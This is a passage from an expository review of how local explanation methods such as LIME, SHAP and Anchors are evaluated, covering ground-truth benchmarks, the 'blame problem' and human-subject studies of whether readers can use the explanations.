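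For example, the newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting", which is part of the message header. A person asked why a message belongs to the atheism group would mark words about belief, not a word from the header. If summaries were scored against those marks, one that included "Posting" would lose points even though it correctly described the classifier. Listing "God" instead would raise the score, but the people using the summary would not find out that the classifier was broken.

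Human marks become more useful when an analyst already has good evidence that the summary is accurate, for example from deleting the listed words. A low overlap then shows that the classifier doesn't reach its decisions the way people do. A hospital might want to know that before using a classifier, even if its accuracy is high.

### The blame problem

In the example of the bank whose classifier uses rent, LIME gets a low score if it ranks rent first and the benchmark's right answer is income. But we can't tell from the score whether LIME fitted its surrogate badly, the classifier learned to use rent when the benchmark's designers expected it to use income, or the designers were mistaken about what determines repayment.

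Akhavan Rahnama calls the uncertainty over whether to fault the explainer or the model the blame problem, and finds it in nearly every kind of evaluation:

- With synthetic data, the model may not have learned the intended features.
- With remove-and-retrain, the new model may not work like the original.
- Some tests scramble a network's weights and expect its explanations to change, but a scrambled network may still make meaningful predictions.
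- With human marks, the model may solve the task by a different route from people.

The list also includes tests that cover the top-ranked features, but the case against them is weaker. In Akhavan Rahnama's example, LIME gives high weights to the body of a bird. The network still predicts a bird when the body is covered, so LIME gets a bad score. Akhavan Rahnama argues that the network is an unreliable basis for judging the summary. But the summary is a claim about the network's behaviour, so that behaviour is the right standard for judging it. If the network still predicts a bird with the body covered, the body was not necessary for that prediction. A better objection is that the covered picture may be far outside the neighbourhood that the summary was meant to describe.

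Akhavan Rahnama prefers to take right answers from interpretable models, using the weight-times-value rule. The answer then comes from the model's own calculation, so a low score can't come from a model that learned the wrong thing. It can still come from how the right answer is defined, as SHAP's scores in OpenXAI show. The rule works for linear and logistic regression and for a simple probabilistic classifier called Gaussian naive Bayes, but each new type of model needs a new rule.

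Removing parts from the input, as FunnyBirds does, also bases the right answer on the trained model's behaviour, and it works for models whose inner workings nobody can interpret. An analyst can combine the approaches to find out what went wrong. In the rent case, changing the income and then the rent while keeping everything else fixed would show that the classifier ignores income, so LIME was not at fault. If the classifier did use income, the next step would be to run LIME with the same settings on a simple formula that uses income and rent. A failure there would point to a problem with LIME or its settings.

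### From test cases to real classifiers

Summary methods are meant for classifiers too complicated to read, but nearly all the known right answers come from simple classifiers or artificial data. Akhavan Rahnama acknowledges this limit for interpretable models. A method that fits a weighted sum can easily recover the weights of a logistic regression, because that classifier is also a weighted sum, apart from the final conversion to a probability. The ordinary decision tree that did best in Piaggesi and colleagues' rule test had a similar advantage, which it would lose on a neural network that classifies photographs.

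The size of the table also matters. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used tables with three columns, and every feature could vary freely. The bank's table might have 60 columns, many of them related. In Piaggesi and colleagues' tests, scores fell quickly as columns were added, so a good result with three features is probably weak evidence about results with 60.

Liu and colleagues try to narrow the gap by imitating real data. For the wine dataset, they measured the correlations among its 11 features, drew artificial wines with the same correlations, and labelled each one according to the most similar real wines. They compared the artificial and real data using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. It averaged 0.20 for the features and was 0.23 for the quality ratings, which they consider a good fit. These figures compare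 only one column at a time. The artificial wines follow a bell curve in every direction, so they lack any pattern in the real wines that correlations don't describe, and a classifier trained on the real wines might depend on such a pattern. Liu and colleagues write that a gap between synthetic and real data almost certainly remains, and that their benchmark can't replace studies with people.

If a method can't find the two features that a short formula uses, even with a suitable definition of importance and enough altered copies, there is little reason to trust it on a network with millions of parameters, but finding them doesn't show that it will work on such a network. Planting a flaw in a realistic model, as Liu and Yang did with their stroke models, makes the test harder and more relevant, but the known right answer then covers only the flaw, so the rest of the summary goes unchecked.

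## Whether people can use the summaries

A summary can be completely correct and still be useless to its reader. To measure how readable a summary is, researchers can time people as they read it and test whether they can then predict the classifier's output on new inputs, which is called forward simulation. They can also test whether readers notice that a classifier is faulty, or make better decisions when using the classifier, such as which loans to approve.

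Many studies just ask people how good an explanation seems, but a popular explanation can fail all four tests. For example, the newsgroup classifier relied on the header word "Posting". Readers would probably like a long, fluent paragraph attributing its predictions to talk of belief and scripture, but it would take longer to read than a list of words. They would also mispredict what happens when someone deletes the header, miss the fault, and use the classifier on web pages, where it does badly.

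### The LIME studies of 2016

Ribeiro and colleagues compared this classifier with a second one, trained after someone had removed many of the misleading words by hand. The original was more accurate on held-out newsgroup messages (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on 1,638 web pages about the same two subjects (57.3% against 69.0%).

Crowd workers with no training in machine learning saw two classifiers' explanations side by side, with up to six words for each of six documents, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. Each version of the experiment had 100 participants, and in every version they were good at picking the better classifier. They did best with LIME explanations of documents selected to cover the important words. A cruder way of listing influential words also worked fairly well. No group chose without explanations, so the experiment doesn't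 show how much the explanations helped.

In the next experiment, ten workers marked words that the worse classifier should ignore. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained it separately on each worker's choices, showed each new version to five more people, and repeated this once, giving 10, then 50, then 250 classifiers. The three rounds took under 11 minutes of work per classifier, and accuracy on the web pages improved considerably. The task suited the workers well because they only had to recognise words unrelated to religion.

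The best-known test used a deliberately bad classifier of wolves and huskies. All the wolves in its 20 training photographs were in snow and none of the huskies were, so it learned to detect snow. Ribeiro and colleagues showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including two mistakes, and asked whether they trusted it and how they thought it told the animals apart. The students answered again after seeing LIME's explanations for the same photographs. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

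No control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Some students may have noticed the snow on second viewing or taken the repeated question as a hint, though a rise from 12 to 25 seems large for either effect. The drop in trust is harder to interpret because the study had no good classifier for comparison, and explanations that made students suspicious of any classifier would have produced the same result.

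### Predicting the classifier, or abstaining

For *Anchors*, Ribeiro and colleagues tested prediction directly, with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students looked at some of a classifier's predictions and then predicted its output on new inputs, first without explanations and then after seeing one or two. They could answer "I don't know" and were asked to predict only when very confident. Precision here is the share of their predictions that were right, and coverage is the share of inputs on which they made one. These are the results before any explanation and after one:

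| Task | Precision, none | Precision, LIME | Precision, anchor | Coverage, none | Coverage, LIME | Coverage, anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 54.8% | 68.3% | 100% | 79.6% | 89.2% | 43.1% |
| Rearrest after prison | 83.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% | 63.5% | 55.4% | 24.6% |
| Questions about picture 1 | 61.5% | 57.5% | 93.0% | 39.8% | 71.5% | 31.9% |
| Questions about picture 2 | 68.4% | 76.3% | 98.9% | 30.8% | 54.2% | 27.3% |

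The students were also faster with anchors, taking 4 to 14 seconds per prediction compared with 9 to 29 with LIME, and 21 of the 26 preferred anchors.

Whether anchors were better depends on how much a confident mistake matters. Out of 100 census records, students with a LIME list would get about 61 right and 28 wrong, while students with an anchor would get 43 right and none wrong. On the rearrest data, students were as precise with LIME as with anchors and answered more than twice as often. On the census data, anchors lost their advantage after a second explanation, when precision was 87.4% with anchors and 89.9% with LIME. LIME failed most clearly on the first picture, where its list made students answer far more often and slightly less accurately than they had with no explanation.

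### Controlled tests of prediction

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, objected that letting people abstain favours very narrow explanations, and that people can score well by guessing the true label when the classifier is usually right. They therefore made people answer every question and chose inputs on which the classifier was wrong half the time. They also kept the explained examples separate from the test inputs, because a LIME list can reveal the prediction it explains.

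In the forward test, people studied 16 examples with the classifier's outputs and predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In the second test, called counterfactual simulation, people saw an input and its output and predicted the output for an altered version, first without and then with an explanation of the original output. The 32 participants, undergraduates with some background in computer science or statistics, gave 2,166 responses about film reviews and census records. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with both tests combined, and the average rating out of 7.

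| Explanation | Change, reviews | Change, census | Rating, reviews | Rating, census |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | 4.78 | 5.36 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | 3.86 | 4.99 |
| Most similar known case | +3.7 | +1.7 | 4.45 | 4.20 |
| Steps to the other class | −1.9 | +5.3 | 3.85 | 4.61 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | 4.47 | 5.10 |

Only LIME's gain on the census records, from a starting accuracy of about 71%, was statistically significant. Hase and Bansal also analysed the same responses grouped by type of test instead. In the counterfactual test, showing the most similar known case raised accuracy by 9.5 points, which was also significant. Two of the 20 comparisons were therefore significant, and about one would be expected by chance if no explanation helped. The margins of error were around ten points, so the study can't rule out moderate benefits from the other explanations.

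People gave the combined explanation the second-highest rating on the census records, but it had almost no effect on their accuracy. More generally, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted better after seeing explanations they had rated highly.

In one of their failures, the classifier called a review positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". In the altered review, "bittersweet" had become "teary" and two other words had changed, so the anchor no longer applied. These changes made the review negative, but LIME had given five words tiny weights, which offered no hint of this. Only 7 of 13 answers were right.

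Later work gives little reason to be more optimistic about text. *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023) used the same before-and-after design and found that people predicted the classifier about equally well with and without explanations, though they already did well without them. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) replaced the people with a trained program, which reached 94.2% with LIME and 89.2% with anchors on a task where people had averaged 81.9% and 75.8%. Both did better with LIME, but the program was given the explanation of the very input it had to predict, so its higher scores don't show that people overlooked useful information.

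### How accurate a summary has to be

Most research tries to make summaries more faithful, on the assumption that readers will benefit. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 200 people and a simulated classifier. Each input was a wiggly curve whose class depended on whether a peak or a valley had been added to it. Random bumps of similar size hid the added feature, so people needed a highlighted region to find it. The researchers varied the position of this region so that it overlapped the true one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice curves with feedback, people predicted the class of 20 more, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

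| Overlap with the true region | Average accuracy | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Readers' accuracy was clearly lower at 70% than at 100%, but did not drop meaningfully further at 55%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. An improvement from 55% to 70% would look impressive in a benchmark but would not have meaningfully helped these readers.

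Even with perfect highlighting, only 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, and many others did little better than guessing. Of those 23, only 12 could name the pattern, and nine named a wrong one. People also judged their own understanding poorly. At 55% overlap, where accuracy was close to chance, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% at full overlap. The threshold may be specific to this task, since a shifted highlight is only one kind of error. A list of familiar words may also be easier to use than a heat map on an abstract curve.

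### From a few summaries to a general rule

Except when they predict altered versions of an explained input, people in these tests have to apply what they learned from some inputs to others. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, make that step explicit. They write the reader's conclusion as a rule that predicts a range of weights for certain words, then score it on many explanations:

coverage = the share of all words to which the rule applies

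validity = the share of those words whose weights fall within the predicted range

sharpness = 1 − the probability that a randomly chosen weight falls within that range

For one film review, SHAP gave "memorable" a weight of 0.48 and "for" a weight of −0.02. A reader might conclude that strongly positive words get large positive weights and that words like "for" hardly matter. Zhou and colleagues tested two versions of the first conclusion on words at least as positive as "memorable".

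| Predicted weight | Coverage | Validity | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 or more | 1.6% | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| −0.01 or more | 1.6% | 90.4% | 28.6% |

The first version is precise but almost always wrong. Although the second is usually right, it gives very little information because 71% of all weights fall within its range. The conclusion about words like "for" was also unreliable, since only 64% of such words had weights between −0.05 and 0.05.

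Looking at more explanations was of limited help. After ten explanations, only one of the simple rules that Zhou and colleagues tried was valid more than 80% of the time. Recording a separate range for every word in 30 explanations did better but produced over 500 rules, with very different ranges for similar words. Their own careful attempt took about three hours and produced nine rules, which covered every word and were valid 89.4% of the time but had a sharpness of only 26.2%.

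Readers extend a local summary too far partly because a list of weights doesn't show that each word's weight depends on the words around it. In "not bad film", "not" has a weight of +0.35, and a reader could reasonably expect it to have a positive weight in "not good film" as well. The list may be accurate for the first review, but nobody has checked the reader's claim about the second. ExSum scores such claims but doesn't show how often real readers make them.

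### Showing readers where a summary stops

People often read more into an explanation than it shows. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people four kinds of explanation of simple medical classifiers and asked them to judge statements as true, false or impossible to infer. All the explanations were faithful, so any misunderstanding came from how people read them. After seeing a counterfactual, only 39% recognised that it didn't reveal which features were most important, hardly better than guessing among three answers. People shown the other kinds of explanation did worse on similar questions. Those who overinterpreted a feature-importance chart were also more confident than those who saw its limits.

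Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026, *Explanation Navigator*) interviewed nine people about a classifier that scored credit applications. Four of them took a feature's negative SHAP value to mean the applicant should increase that feature. That can be wrong, because a feature's effect can reverse at high values, as creatinine's did in the pneumonia model. All nine assumed trends for one applicant would hold for others. Showing three kinds of explanation on one screen didn't reliably correct these mistakes, because people kept relying on the one they found most intuitive.

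They then tested a remedy with 316 people. One group saw an explanation with a short note on what it meant. A second could also question a chatbot, which told them when the explanation couldn't answer their question and why. For a third group, the chatbot also supplied an explanation that could. Everyone then answered questions about new applicants without the chatbot. The table shows how often people recognised that the explanation couldn't answer a question, for SHAP values and for curves showing how one applicant's score changes as a feature varies.

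| Help given beforehand | SHAP values | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Short note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that explains the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also supplies a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People also got better at the answerable questions, so they had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell" to everything. For SHAP values, accuracy on these questions rose from 67.6% to about 80% with either chatbot. But the chatbot groups spent six or seven minutes more with the explanations and had to ask at least ten questions, so some of the gain may come from practice. The chatbot's notes also covered misreadings from the interviews, which were similar to those in the test.

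Another approach is for the summary itself to state where it applies. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) uses the term "explicitly scoped rules" for explanations that describe the region where they apply, such as anchors and paths through a decision tree. *VINE* (2019) groups records that the model treats alike and describes each group. The Anchors study suggests that readers respect a stated range, since students with an anchor declined to predict more often than students with a LIME list on all four tasks. None of these studies tested printing a weighted list's neighbourhood beside it, which would be the simplest way to show where the list applies.

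### Length and the reader

A longer summary can match the classifier's behaviour more closely, but people may use it less well. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which 1,250 lay people estimated a model's output better when the model had two features rather than eight. It also describes a study in which primary care physicians who received fuller explanations relied too much on a diagnostic system, even though they knew it could be wrong.

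Lengthening a summary helps more in some forms than in others. For "not bad film", adding the second word barely improves a weighted list, but it lets a tree match the classifier exactly. Extra material can also help experienced readers. In *Best of both worlds* (2021), people with machine-learning experience predicted an image classifier's output significantly better when they had local explanations as well as global ones.

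In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues suggested making the list as long as the user can handle, and expected specialists to cope with forms of summary that lay people could not. They didn't vary the length in their own studies. The right length also depends on what the reader needs to do. Our loan applicant may need to know only one change that would reverse the decision. A short list is riskier for an auditor looking for a hidden fault. With Telnoff and colleagues' scanned documents, for example, a list of ten superpixels would often have left out the identification code that revealed the document type. A very long summary, such as one of GPT-6 Astra's 128-term formulas, has room for such details but is hard to search.
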